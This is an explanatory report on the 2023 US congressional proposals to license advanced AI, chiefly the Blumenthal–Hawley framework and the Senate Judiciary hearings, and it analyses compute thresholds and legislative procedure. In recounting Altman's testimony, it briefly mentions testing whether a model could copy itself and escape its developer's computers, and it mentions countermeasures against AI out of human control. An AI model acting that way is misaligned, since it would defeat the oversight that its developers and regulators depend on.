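# US congressional proposals of 2023 to license advanced AI

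## What did it mean in 2023 to propose licensing AI?

Federal licensing of advanced AI would require a company to get the US government's permission before building or releasing the most capable AI models. Several such proposals circulated in Washington in 2023, but Congress enacted none of them. The Center for AI Policy, a new advocacy group in Washington, announced a licensing proposal in August and published a full bill text the following spring. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, published a one-page outline that called for a licensing body. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, held private meetings on AI, called the AI Insight Forums, from September to December.

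People in these debates often used "licensing" loosely, for anything from a form that a company files to a veto that an agency holds.

### Licences, registers, certificates and lawsuits

A licensing rule forbids an activity until a public authority has approved it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works for vaccines in the United States. A company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extensive information on the product, its manufacturer, the preclinical and clinical studies and the draft label, then wait while the agency reviews the file and, in some cases, inspects the manufacturer. A company that sells a vaccine without the licence breaks the law even if the vaccine works. Licensing laws differ in how much discretion they give agencies. Some spell out what an applicant must show, while export licences depend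 on an official's review of each transaction.

Registration requires less than licensing. People who form a company file its name and a contact address with a state office, which records them without judging whether the business is sound. The penalties for not filing can still be heavy. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a person who agrees to act for a foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days. The department does not decide whether the person may take the client, but a wilful violation of the act can bring up to five years in prison.

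A law's label does not reliably show whether it creates a registration or a licensing requirement. The Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it weighs each pesticide's costs and benefits before approving it, so Guha and colleagues count this as a registration requirement that works like a licence. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a 2023 Stanford policy brief by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, defines AI registration in a way that allows a ban on unregistered models, which also sounds like licensing. A useful test is to treat a rule as licensing if the authority can refuse a company that has filed a complete and truthful form.

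Certification is a statement by the developer or an outside auditor that a system meets a standard. A toy maker that sells in the European Union typically signs a declaration that the toy meets the safety rules and prints the CE mark on the toy. No official has to approve the toy first, though officials can pull it from shops later if the declaration proves false. A law can make certification compulsory, which makes it resemble a licence from the company's side, but the developer or auditor still judges whether the product meets the standard.

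Liability applies after harm occurs. Someone who falls from a defective ladder can sue the maker for damages, and the prospect of such suits gives makers a reason to be careful, but nobody has to approve the ladder before it goes on sale. Under ordinary negligence law, the injured person must show that the maker was careless. The Center for AI Policy wanted strict liability for severe harms from AI, meaning that the injured person would not have to prove carelessness.

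One bill or outline can combine all of these, and most of the 2023 proposals combined at least two. They also differed in what the licence covered. A licence can allow a company to carry on a whole line of work, as a law licence does for a lawyer. It can instead cover one act, either training a particular model or releasing it. The Center for AI Policy called its version of the single-act licence a permit. Guha and colleagues found that most AI licensing proposals required a licence for deployment, when a model is released to users, while some people wanted to require one earlier, for development, because thieves could steal a dangerous model that its developer never meant to release.

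### Frameworks, bills, model legislation and forums

The proposals also came in documents of very different legal weight. A legislative framework is a short statement by lawmakers of what a bill should contain. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which AGORA's database of AI laws and proposals reproduces as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), has five paragraphs, and almost every sentence uses the word "should". It has no definitions section, no penalties and no bill number. Congress cannot vote on such a text or send it to a committee. Its use is political, because it publicly commits two senators from opposing parties to a position and lets companies and advocates respond before anyone drafts legal language. When the senators released it, Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan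 Framework for AI Legislation*.

Frameworks vary in how much they commit their authors to. Schumer also had one, the SAFE Innovation Framework, which "lacks reference to concrete policies", wrote Anna Lenhart, a policy fellow at George Washington University who kept a running list of AI bills, in *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (2023).

An introduced bill is a full legal text that a member of Congress has formally submitted. It gets a number, goes to a committee, and can become law. In July 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced S. 2597, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which would have required dominant online platforms to obtain a licence to operate. Introduction does not guarantee a vote, however. *The Landscape of US AI Legislation*, a September 2023 newsletter issue from the research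 group Center for AI Safety, reviewed the AI bills then before Congress and noted that none had come to a vote.

Model legislation has the form and detail of a bill, but an outside group writes it. The Center for AI Policy wrote in *Model Legislation* (2024) that it hoped congressional offices would "use part or all" of its text. An office short of technical staff can adopt a finished definition or enforcement clause and save months of drafting. But the text has no formal standing in Congress unless a member introduces it. The draft had no congressional sponsors at the time of its release, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a post on the web forum LessWrong.

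Schumer's Insight Forums produced no legal text, and they had no power to amend a bill or send one to the Senate floor. They took place behind closed doors and outside the committee system. In a formal committee hearing, witnesses submit written testimony, senators question them in turn, and the public can normally watch. The forums let senators hear company heads and critics in the same room and look for common ground.

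### How a Senate bill becomes law

Creating a new federal licensing agency requires an act of Congress. Only members may introduce bills, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). A senator usually works with the chamber's staff lawyers to turn a policy into legal language, collects co-sponsors and gives the text to the clerks. The bill then goes to the committee that handles its main subject.

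Most bills stop in committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider, and the chair chooses which ones get attention. The committee may hold a hearing on a bill the chair takes up, but the more important step is the markup, a meeting at which members propose and vote on changes. It ends with a majority vote to "report" the bill, or recommend it to the full Senate. Reported bills go onto a calendar, but the Senate never takes up many of them.

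Before the Senate can debate a bill on the floor, it must agree to take the bill up, and senators can debate that question too. Under Senate rules, a simple majority cannot end most debates, so opponents can hold up a bill by continuing to talk or threatening to, which is called a filibuster. Senators can limit debate through a procedure called cloture. At least 16 senators sign a motion, the Senate waits two days of session, and then three-fifths of all senators, normally 60 of 100, must vote for it. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. A bill may need 60 votes twice, once to limit debate on taking it up and again to limit debate on the bill itself. The final vote requires only a simple majority, but a bill with 55 supporters may never get that far.

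The Senate avoids all this for much of its business by unanimous consent. The majority leader asks whether anyone objects to taking up a bill on agreed terms, and if nobody does, the Senate proceeds at once. One objection blocks the request, so this route is effectively closed to contested measures. Senators can also tell their party leader in advance that they will object, which is known as a hold. The Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2019) notes that senators can often bring a proposal to the floor another way, by offering it as an amendment to an unrelated bill, even if no committee has studied it.

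The House of Representatives must then pass the same text, and either the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. All of this has to happen within one Congress, which lasts two years. The 118th Congress began on 3 January 2023 and ended on 3 January 2025. Any bill not enacted by then lapsed, and its sponsors had to reintroduce it.

The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) shows how an AI bill can run out of time. It was introduced in November 2023, with Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, among its sponsors. The Commerce Committee voted to report it on 31 July 2024 (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, 2023), but the formal report reached the Senate only on 18 December (Bill Sponsor, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation,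 and Accountability Act of 2023*, 2023). That left 16 days, over Christmas, for the Senate and House to pass the bill and the president to sign it before the Congress ended.

### Training compute and FLOP

Any licensing rule has to specify which AI systems need a licence, and several proposals from this period did so with a numerical threshold. The usual measure is training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals.

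FLOP measures a total number of operations, and FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. The two are easy to mix up because some writers use "FLOPS" for both. Guha and colleagues expand "FLOPS" as "floating-point operations per second" in a passage about thresholds, where the relevant measure is the total.

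A simple formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the values inside the model that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It uses the parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, then needs roughly four more operations to work out how to adjust it.

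The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, falls just under a training-compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That much arithmetic would take about 266 years on a single chip running at a steady 10^14 FLOP/s, or about seven weeks on 2,000 such chips.

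A developer chooses N and D, so it can estimate the total before training starts. Outsiders can estimate it only if the developer publishes the figures. OpenAI did not publish them for GPT-4, the one model that Blumenthal and Hawley named in their framework.

There is also no agreed rule on which computation to count. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. They leave out trial runs and later fine-tuning, which adapts the model to particular tasks. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, counts the computation used to improve a model at every stage before its release. Two laws with the same threshold could therefore cover different models.

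### Main documents, May 2023 to April 2024

In August 2023, Larsen (2023) announced in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* that the group had proposed legislation on licensing, hardware monitoring and strict liability. The group did not post the text that sorts AI systems into tiers until 11 March 2024, on the page *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (Center for AI Policy, 2024). It launched the text to the press on 9 April with *Release* (Center for AI Policy, 2024).

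| Date | Document or event | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing with Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Public hearing | Altman asks for an agency that licenses advanced AI |
| 27 July 2023 | Warren–Graham Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act (S. 2597) | Introduced bill | Licence to operate for dominant online platforms |
| 28 August 2023 | Center for AI Policy's first announcement | Advocacy proposal | Licensing, hardware monitoring and strict liability |
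| 7 September 2023 | Blumenthal–Hawley framework, announced on 8 September | Legislative framework | Licensing by an independent oversight body |
| September–December 2023 | Senate AI Insight Forums | Closed forum | Private discussions between senators and invited guests |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden's Executive Order 14110 | Presidential order | Reporting duties above a training compute threshold |
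| November 2023 | Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) | Introduced bill | A framework for AI innovation and accountability |
| 11 March 2024 | Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, posted online | Model legislation | Center for AI Policy's tiered text, with permits |
| 9 April 2024 | The same act, press launch | Model legislation | Full text with a summary and a section-by-section explainer |

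## How did licensing reach the Senate's agenda?

Licensing reached the Senate's agenda mainly through two hearings of the Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican. At the first, on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an agency to license the most capable AI models, but both senators voiced doubts about new agencies. By the second, on 25 July, Blumenthal had decided the country needed such an agency and put licensing on his list of standards for a bill. Hawley remained more interested in letting people sue AI companies.

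### Altman's proposal, 16 May

Senators of both parties came to the May hearing unhappy with how Congress had handled social media. Several linked harm to children to Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that generally protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Blumenthal said in his opening statement that Congress now had a second chance. He did not mention licensing, but he wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He also wanted bans on some uses and liability for harm.

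A few minutes later, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for the development and release of models above a threshold of capabilities, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). A company might need approval to build such a model as well as to release it.

Lindsey Graham, the South Carolina Republican who would co-sponsor the Warren–Graham bill in July, embraced the idea. He said nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked Altman whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman said yes, and agreed that the agency issuing the licences should be able to revoke them. Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to plead for regulation.

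Altman gave the fullest version of his plan to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who had asked each witness for two or three specific rules:

1. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", enforce safety standards and revoke licences.
2. The standards would include tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. One such test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
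3. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards, so that the decision did not rest only on the company and the agency.

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman said he loved his current job but offered to recommend qualified people.

Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, could not picture a licensing scheme for such a broad technology. When Altman suggested that AI-generated images should carry labels, she pointed out that Congress could require labels without licensing anyone. Altman agreed. He said the case for licensing was about future systems, as companies moved towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He did not think the models available then needed a licensing agency. The licensing framework that Blumenthal and Hawley released that September did include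 an existing model, GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest at the time of the hearing.

### Compute or capabilities

Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, told Altman that any law would need a section defining what it regulated, and asked him to "take a stab at it". Altman offered two ways to decide which models to cover. The easier was to require a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. He said this threshold would have to change over time, and might have to fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, a fixed threshold will miss some models that would have needed a licence under the old method.

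Altman preferred a list of capabilities, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman wanted to answer later in writing, but then named the ability to persuade or manipulate people and the ability to help create new biological agents.

The hearing left problems with both approaches unresolved. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can fully test a model's capabilities only once it exists. A capability threshold therefore fits a licence for release much better than the licence for development that Altman also wanted. His persuasion example was also very broad. Earlier that morning he had told Hawley that these models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election coming the next year. Read literally, his threshold might have covered models already on the market, which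 he had just told Hirono did not need licensing.

Altman wanted lighter rules for small companies, independent researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models or code for others to use. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who had already concluded that Congress needed to create an agency, asked what could go wrong with one. Altman answered that it could slow American companies enough for China to move ahead, or impose costs that OpenAI could bear but a start-up could not. He also saw some benefit in having only a few companies developing the most advanced AI, since regulators would have fewer to watch.

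### Marcus and the 100 million users

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a longtime critic of current AI methods, also wanted an agency. He thought existing bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission could deal with parts of the problem, but that there were too many risks, and the technology moved too fast, for each agency to manage its own share. He proposed a Cabinet-level organisation with technical staff to coordinate the existing agencies.

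Marcus modeled his proposal on the FDA. Before releasing a product widely, a company would make a "safety case", an argument that the product's benefits outweighed its harms, and outside scientists would review it. The agency would monitor products after release and could recall them. Marcus gave the example of Auto-GPT, open-source software that let an AI system use the internet and work with source code. Outsiders had built it within weeks of OpenAI releasing plugins for ChatGPT, and he thought somebody should have checked for cybersecurity problems first.

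Marcus based his threshold on the number of users. He worried about companies releasing a product to 100 million people without outside review, and suggested that they could try it on one million or ten million first. Research could continue in the meantime. A user threshold would cover a weak but popular chatbot that a compute threshold would miss, but it would do little about a dangerous model that a company kept for itself or that thieves stole before release.

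Marcus agreed with Altman that an agency was needed, but he warned Welch about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. He said rules could make Congress appear to be acting while mainly keeping small competitors out.

### IBM's alternative

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked Congress for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Congress would define which uses were high-risk and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, they would also have to assess the system's effects on the public, including by testing it for bias, and attest that they had done so.

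Under this approach, a language model would face heavy duties if it sorted job applications but few if it wrote advertising copy. Montgomery said the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, was consistent with her idea. She also noted that companies are already responsible for discrimination in hiring or lending, whether or not they relied on software.

Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke for one user and election disinformation for the next, and she did not see how a regulator would separate the uses. This is a serious problem for applying use-based rules to general-purpose chatbots, because developers do not know in advance what people will ask for, and users who spread election disinformation are unlikely to comply with a requirement to file an impact assessment.

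Montgomery's opposition to an agency weakened as the questioning went on. She first told Graham that she did not think the country needed one, because existing regulators could act in their own fields and Congress should not delay dealing with present risks. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that those regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and she agreed. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialised agency as well, she answered "absolutely". She also told Graham that some AI tools might need a licence. IBM's prepared position was a real alternative to Altman's, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript shows that the two witnesses disagreed less under questioning than in their opening statements.

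### Blumenthal's and Hawley's doubts

Blumenthal, who had spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, distrusted agencies without adequate resources. He said Congress could create ten agencies, but if it did not give them money and scientific expertise, the companies would "run circles around them". He estimated that there were five failures for every regulatory success, and said the FDA, which Marcus had held up as a model, had failures too.

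Senator Josh Hawley objected that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they are supposed to watch, though he allowed that this one might be different. He proposed a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI, including through class actions. Marcus thought this would be too slow, since litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether Marcus really thought courts were slower than Congress, and added that the threat of a lawsuit was itself powerful. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people could not already sue OpenAI. The press release from Hawley's office that day, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), mentioned election integrity and company liability in its headline.

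### The second hearing, 25 July

The subcommittee met again ten weeks later. *The Future is Here* (2023), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, counts this as the Judiciary Committee's fifth AI hearing of the year. In the meantime, Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would stop AI companies from using Section 230 as a defence in court. The previous Friday, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them unspecific and unenforceable.

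He then said he had concluded that the country needed "some kind of regulatory agency" that would also fund research on countermeasures against AI systems out of human control. The second of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) volumes contains his list of standards for legislation. The first was a licensing regime for companies engaged in "high-risk AI development". The next standard was testing and auditing by independent third parties or, preferably, by the new agency. He also listed legal limits on AI's use in areas such as elections and nuclear warfare, and transparency requirements, including labels on AI-generated material and access to data for researchers.

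All three witnesses favoured strong federal rules, but they proposed different measures. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wanted mandatory tests. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. It found that existing AI tools could fill in some steps of making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from the trend and saw a substantial risk that AI could supply all the missing steps in two to three years. He therefore argued that testing rules had to be in place by about 2025 or 2026.

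Amodei said new models should have to pass a "rigorous battery of safety tests" before public release, including tests by third parties and government security experts. He did not call this licensing, but the scheme works as a licence for release if a public authority can block a model that fails. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran it. He was mainly concerned that nobody yet knew how to test models well, and that without better methods the scheme would be a rubber stamp. He compared the situation to the first years of aviation, when engineers were still learning what made planes crash, and wanted rules that would change as understanding improved.

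Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal whose research helped create modern AI, asked for licensing outright. Under his proposal, people and organisations would need licences that came with standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm, and independent auditors would check their work. Bengio estimated that good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but he did not tell the subcommittee how he reached that figure. He wanted a single agency because he thought Congress could not write every necessary rule in advance and the United States needed one voice when dealing with other countries.

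Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also supported licensing and an agency, but he emphasized recalls more. A developer would have to take a system that broke certain rules off the market until it could show that the system would not do so again. His examples of violations ranged from helping terrorists build biological weapons to defaming real people. He expected the prospect of going out of business to push companies to understand their own systems. He thought this pressure was essential because government could not match the industry's spending, which he put at about $10 billion a month for AGI start-ups, or ten times the National Science Foundation's budget.

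Russell's defamation rule, if applied strictly, could have removed every AI system from the market, because false statements about people were common in the systems of 2023. In May, Marcus had told the senators about a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment. Russell expected developers to object that they could not prevent such statements, and he called this "no excuse". Blumenthal liked recalls but said that consumers often ignored them, so someone would have to enforce them. Amodei supported recalls as a backstop for models that passed their tests but later proved unsafe.

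### Which systems to cover

Nobody at the July hearing proposed a specific amount of compute as the threshold for a licence. Bengio suggested considering who has access to a system, how well its behaviour matches human values, how powerful it is (which depends partly on computing resources), and how much it can affect the world, for instance through the internet. These factors could guide an agency's judgment, but a company could not use them to work out whether it needed a licence. Bengio thought government should define what counts as a dangerous system and keep updating the definition. Amodei spoke of "new and more powerful models" without saying how much more powerful, and Russell's recall rules depended on what a system did, regardless of its size.

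The witnesses differed most on open-weight models. Bengio wanted governments to stop companies from releasing more large ones, because someone with little money could adapt a published model to run disinformation accounts. Amodei had no firm objection to the models already released and saw room for small and medium-sized ones. He worried about larger releases over the next few years, because a developer can cut off users or change a model while running it on its own servers, but loses that control once the model is published. Russell focused on liability, saying that a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets would bear some responsibility for a bomb even if the packet carried a warning. In May, Altman had spoken of open-source development mainly as something to protect.

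The witnesses on the panel gave Blumenthal little reason to reconsider licensing. None came from a company that released open-weight models, and nobody repeated IBM's argument for regulating only how AI is used.

### What the senators kept

Blumenthal adopted Altman's proposals for a licence, an agency and independent audits, but changed what the licence covered. Altman had wanted the agency to license efforts above a threshold, while Blumenthal wanted to license companies and replaced the threshold with "high-risk", which he did not define. His July list also left out Altman's lighter rules for small developers and Marcus's test of 100 million users. He kept the limits on particular uses that IBM favoured, but in addition to licensing. He did not adopt Montgomery's initial preference for leaving the work to existing regulators.

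Blumenthal did not support a pause in AI development at either hearing. In May, Hawley asked about an open letter that called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus had signed it but told the senators he cared more about holding back deployment. Altman thought safety standards made more sense than a fixed pause, and Blumenthal said the rest of the world would not wait.

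Hawley said nothing about licensing in July. He said his priorities for legislation were workers, children, consumers and national security. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, the supply of chips from Taiwan and the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent and sexual material for ChatGPT. He presented the right to sue as the foundation for everything else, because rights that people cannot enforce in court "don't mean anything".

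Blumenthal accepted this argument and combined it with his own. He said on 25 July that agencies do become captive to industries and that private lawsuits are a good check on that. An agency could act before a model caused harm, which answered Marcus's complaint that courts were slow, and people could still sue if the agency was too lenient. The two senators could therefore support the same package for different reasons. Six weeks later they published the framework calling for both licensing and an independent oversight body. They discussed it at a hearing on 12 September with witnesses from Microsoft, Nvidia and Boston University (Miller 2023, *Transcript*).

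## What did the Blumenthal–Hawley framework propose?

Blumenthal and Hawley proposed requiring companies that develop advanced general-purpose AI models, or models for high-risk uses, to hold a licence from a new, independent federal body. Licensing is the first of five parts in their one-page framework. The others cover legal liability, exports, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. According to the New York Times report *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws* (Kang, 2023), the senators described the plan in interviews on Thursday 7 September 2023. They announced it the next day, which is probably why records of the framework carry two different dates.

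### The licensing clause

The licensing clause has five sentences in the official text from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. It applies to companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models used in "high-risk situations", such as facial recognition. These companies would register with the oversight body and give it information about their models. To hold a licence, they would also have to maintain four programmes. The senators did not define them, but in ordinary usage the terms mean roughly this:

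- **Risk management:** working out what could go wrong with a model and deciding what to do about it.
- **Pre-deployment testing:** checking the model before customers or the public can use it.
- **Data governance:** keeping track of where the data comes from, how good it is and who may use it.
- **Adverse incident reporting:** telling the authority when a model has contributed to harm.

All four are things a company does, and none is a standard that a model has to meet. Read literally, the clause would let a company keep its licence after releasing a model that did badly in tests, as long as it had a testing programme. In July, Amodei had asked for a stricter rule that would require models to pass a set of tests before release. Blumenthal and Hawley may have intended the same, since a testing rule without consequences would achieve little, but they did not include that requirement in the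 framework.

The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses", which strictly covers applicants but not companies that already have a licence. The clause also does not let the body revoke a licence, although Altman had agreed with Graham in May that an agency should be able to. The senators, both former attorneys general of their states, suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the law as well, so that a state could act against a company even if the federal body did not.

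The body's staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules, intended to prevent capture and the "revolving door", in which officials move between an agency and the companies it regulates. Hawley had raised the danger of capture at a hearing in May. The framework does not specify how long former officials would have to wait before joining an AI company, or whether staff could own shares in one. Blumenthal had worried at the same hearing about agencies without money or scientific expertise, but the framework does not cover the new body's budget or how it would recruit technical staff.

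The body would also monitor technological developments and the economic effects of AI, including on employment. Blumenthal opened the September hearing by saying that the framework did not deal directly with mass unemployment, but near the end he said that it "very much focuses on treatment of workers". The text fits his opening remark better, because the body would report on jobs but would have no duty to train anyone.

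### Registration or licensing?

The framework's licensing clause has "Licensing Regime" in its heading, but its first sentence would only require companies to "register". The next sentence uses the term "licensing requirements", which would include registering information about models.

Published accounts described the framework's licensing clause differently. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that the senators wanted to restrict work on models like GPT-4 to companies with licences. A law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), described the same clause as a duty to register. Inside Privacy mentioned the licensing regime but explained its scope by saying who would have to register.

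The framework is better read as proposing licensing, because the senators wanted to make licences conditional on the four programmes. A company that admitted to having no testing programme would presumably not get a licence. Blumenthal also listed "license requirements" first among the framework's principles in a statement reproduced in *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2023). On this reading, registration would be one step in applying for a licence.

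The framework's licensing clause does not make it illegal to develop or release a covered model without a licence, which is the provision a licensing law most needs. A drafter who preferred a weaker bill could have proposed a register with audits and still claimed to be following the framework.

### GPT-4 and facial recognition

The framework covers general-purpose models based on their capabilities and other models based on their use. It relies on a single example to define each category.

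The framework gives GPT-4 as its example of a "sophisticated" general-purpose model. The senators gave no FLOP figure, capability test or number of users, although witnesses had suggested all three approaches in May. It is unclear whether GPT-4 was meant as the minimum or just as a typical case. The free version of ChatGPT at the time ran on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model that was certainly general-purpose but may not have been "sophisticated". A drafter could not simply have used GPT-4's training compute as the threshold, because OpenAI had not published it. The Center for AI Policy suggested numerical thresholds for the framework.

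The framework would have required OpenAI to get a licence for GPT-4, whereas the definitions in two industry testimonies covered only its successors. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony for the September hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), wrote that the White House's voluntary commitments applied to models more capable than released systems such as GPT-4. In *Testimony of Bill Dally*, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally (2023), defined frontier models as a coming generation that would "vastly exceed" anything available, and expressly excluded the current versions of ChatGPT and Meta's Llama. OpenAI had been selling GPT-4 since March, and the senators did not explain whether it could keep doing so while it applied for a licence.

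Facial recognition is an odd example of a high-risk situation, because it is a technology. The same kind of software can unlock a phone or help police pick a suspect out of a crowd. The framework does not list which uses need a licence, so anyone drafting a bill from it would have had to decide whether to license all facial recognition or only some uses, and then make similar decisions for hiring, lending, medicine and anything else Congress considered high-risk.

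The framework would also put the duty to register on the company that develops a model, even though customers often decide how it is used. A company might sell an image-recognition model to shops for counting stock and learn a year later that a police force had adapted it to identify people. Read literally, the framework would then require the developer to register. A workable bill would probably have to limit the developer's duty to uses it advertised or could foresee, or put the duty on the customer.

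Finally, the clause refers only to "companies". Universities, government laboratories and individuals also build AI models, and some publish them for anyone to download.

### Liability, exports, transparency and consumers

The framework's second part would make AI companies liable when their systems breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognised harm. Both the oversight body and the people harmed could sue them. Congress would clarify that Section 230 does not protect AI companies, as the two senators had proposed in a separate bill. Congress would also directly prohibit some harms, including sexual deepfakes of real people made without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference.

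The framework leaves open whether an injured person would have to prove that the company was careless, and whether a licence would protect the company from lawsuits. Federal approval can have that effect in American law, as it does for certain medical devices, where it blocks many state-law claims against the makers. Hawley regarded the right to sue as the foundation of the package, so he would hardly have accepted a licence that blocked lawsuits.

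The third part calls for export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced AI models and hardware to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that commit gross human rights violations. The government already restricted sales of some advanced chips to China. Models are harder to control. Dally told the hearing that the parameters of even very large ones would fit on a big USB drive. The senators did not address open-weight models, which developers publish and so in effect export to every country at once.

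The part on transparency has several separate duties:

- Developers would disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it.
- People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system.
- Providers would watermark deepfakes or label them by some other technical means.
- The oversight body would run a public database of models and systems, including serious incidents.

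The senators did not limit these duties to companies that needed a licence. The disclosure rule applies to "A.I. models" in general, so the developer of a simple spam filter would apparently have to tell its users about the training data. A bill would need either a second definition of the models covered by this part or some exemptions.

The last part would require companies that deploy AI in high-risk or consequential situations to have "safety brakes", such as notices and human review. A bank that used AI to refuse someone a loan, for example, would have to tell the applicant, who could ask for a person to review the decision. Smith also praised the framework's safety brakes, but he used the term for a way to shut down AI that controls an electricity grid or water supply, which he compared to the brake that stops a falling lift. A drafter would have had to choose one meaning or include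 both. The same part would give people control over how AI systems use their personal data and place "strict limits" on generative AI involving children, without setting an age.

### What a drafter would still have had to decide

Staff who tried to turn the licensing clause into a bill would have faced at least five more questions:

1. **Which activity needs a licence?** "Companies developing" suggests that the duty begins before release, but testing before deployment is the only condition tied to a particular moment.
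2. **Does one licence cover all of a company's models?** If it does, a company could release its next model without waiting for approval. If each model needs its own licence, the body would have far more work, but it could stop a particular release.
3. **Who is the developer of a modified model?** Thousands of businesses might adapt one general-purpose model to their own needs, and a bill could license all of them or only the company that trained the original.
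4. **When may the body refuse?** Applicants would need to know what counts as an adequate programme, how long a decision takes and where they can appeal.
5. **What happens to a company that operates without a licence?** The framework mentions enforcement but sets no fine or other penalty.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, identified a more basic gap. It argued that before the government could license AI companies appropriately, it had to define the key elements of safety, responsibility and harm that it wanted them to address. Otherwise, a licensing official would be checking a risk management programme without knowing which risks it was supposed to manage. CSET's executive director had nonetheless told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency to license AI software.

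CSET offered its work on the AI Incident Database, which collects cases of harm caused by AI systems, as a starting point for defining the harms. Such records could help a drafter decide which uses of facial recognition are high-risk, because people have used the technology for years. They would be less useful for the dangers Amodei had described in July, such as help with biological weapons, where licensing was meant to prevent the first incident.

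### Microsoft's support for licensing

The subcommittee discussed the framework on 12 September. Blumenthal invited criticism, saying that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship", and claimed that he could trace its proposals to comments by Altman and other witnesses. He said the licensing regime was for companies "engaged in high-risk AI development", the same phrase he had used in July. The framework's text is broader, because it also covers sophisticated general-purpose models that nobody has shown to be high-risk.

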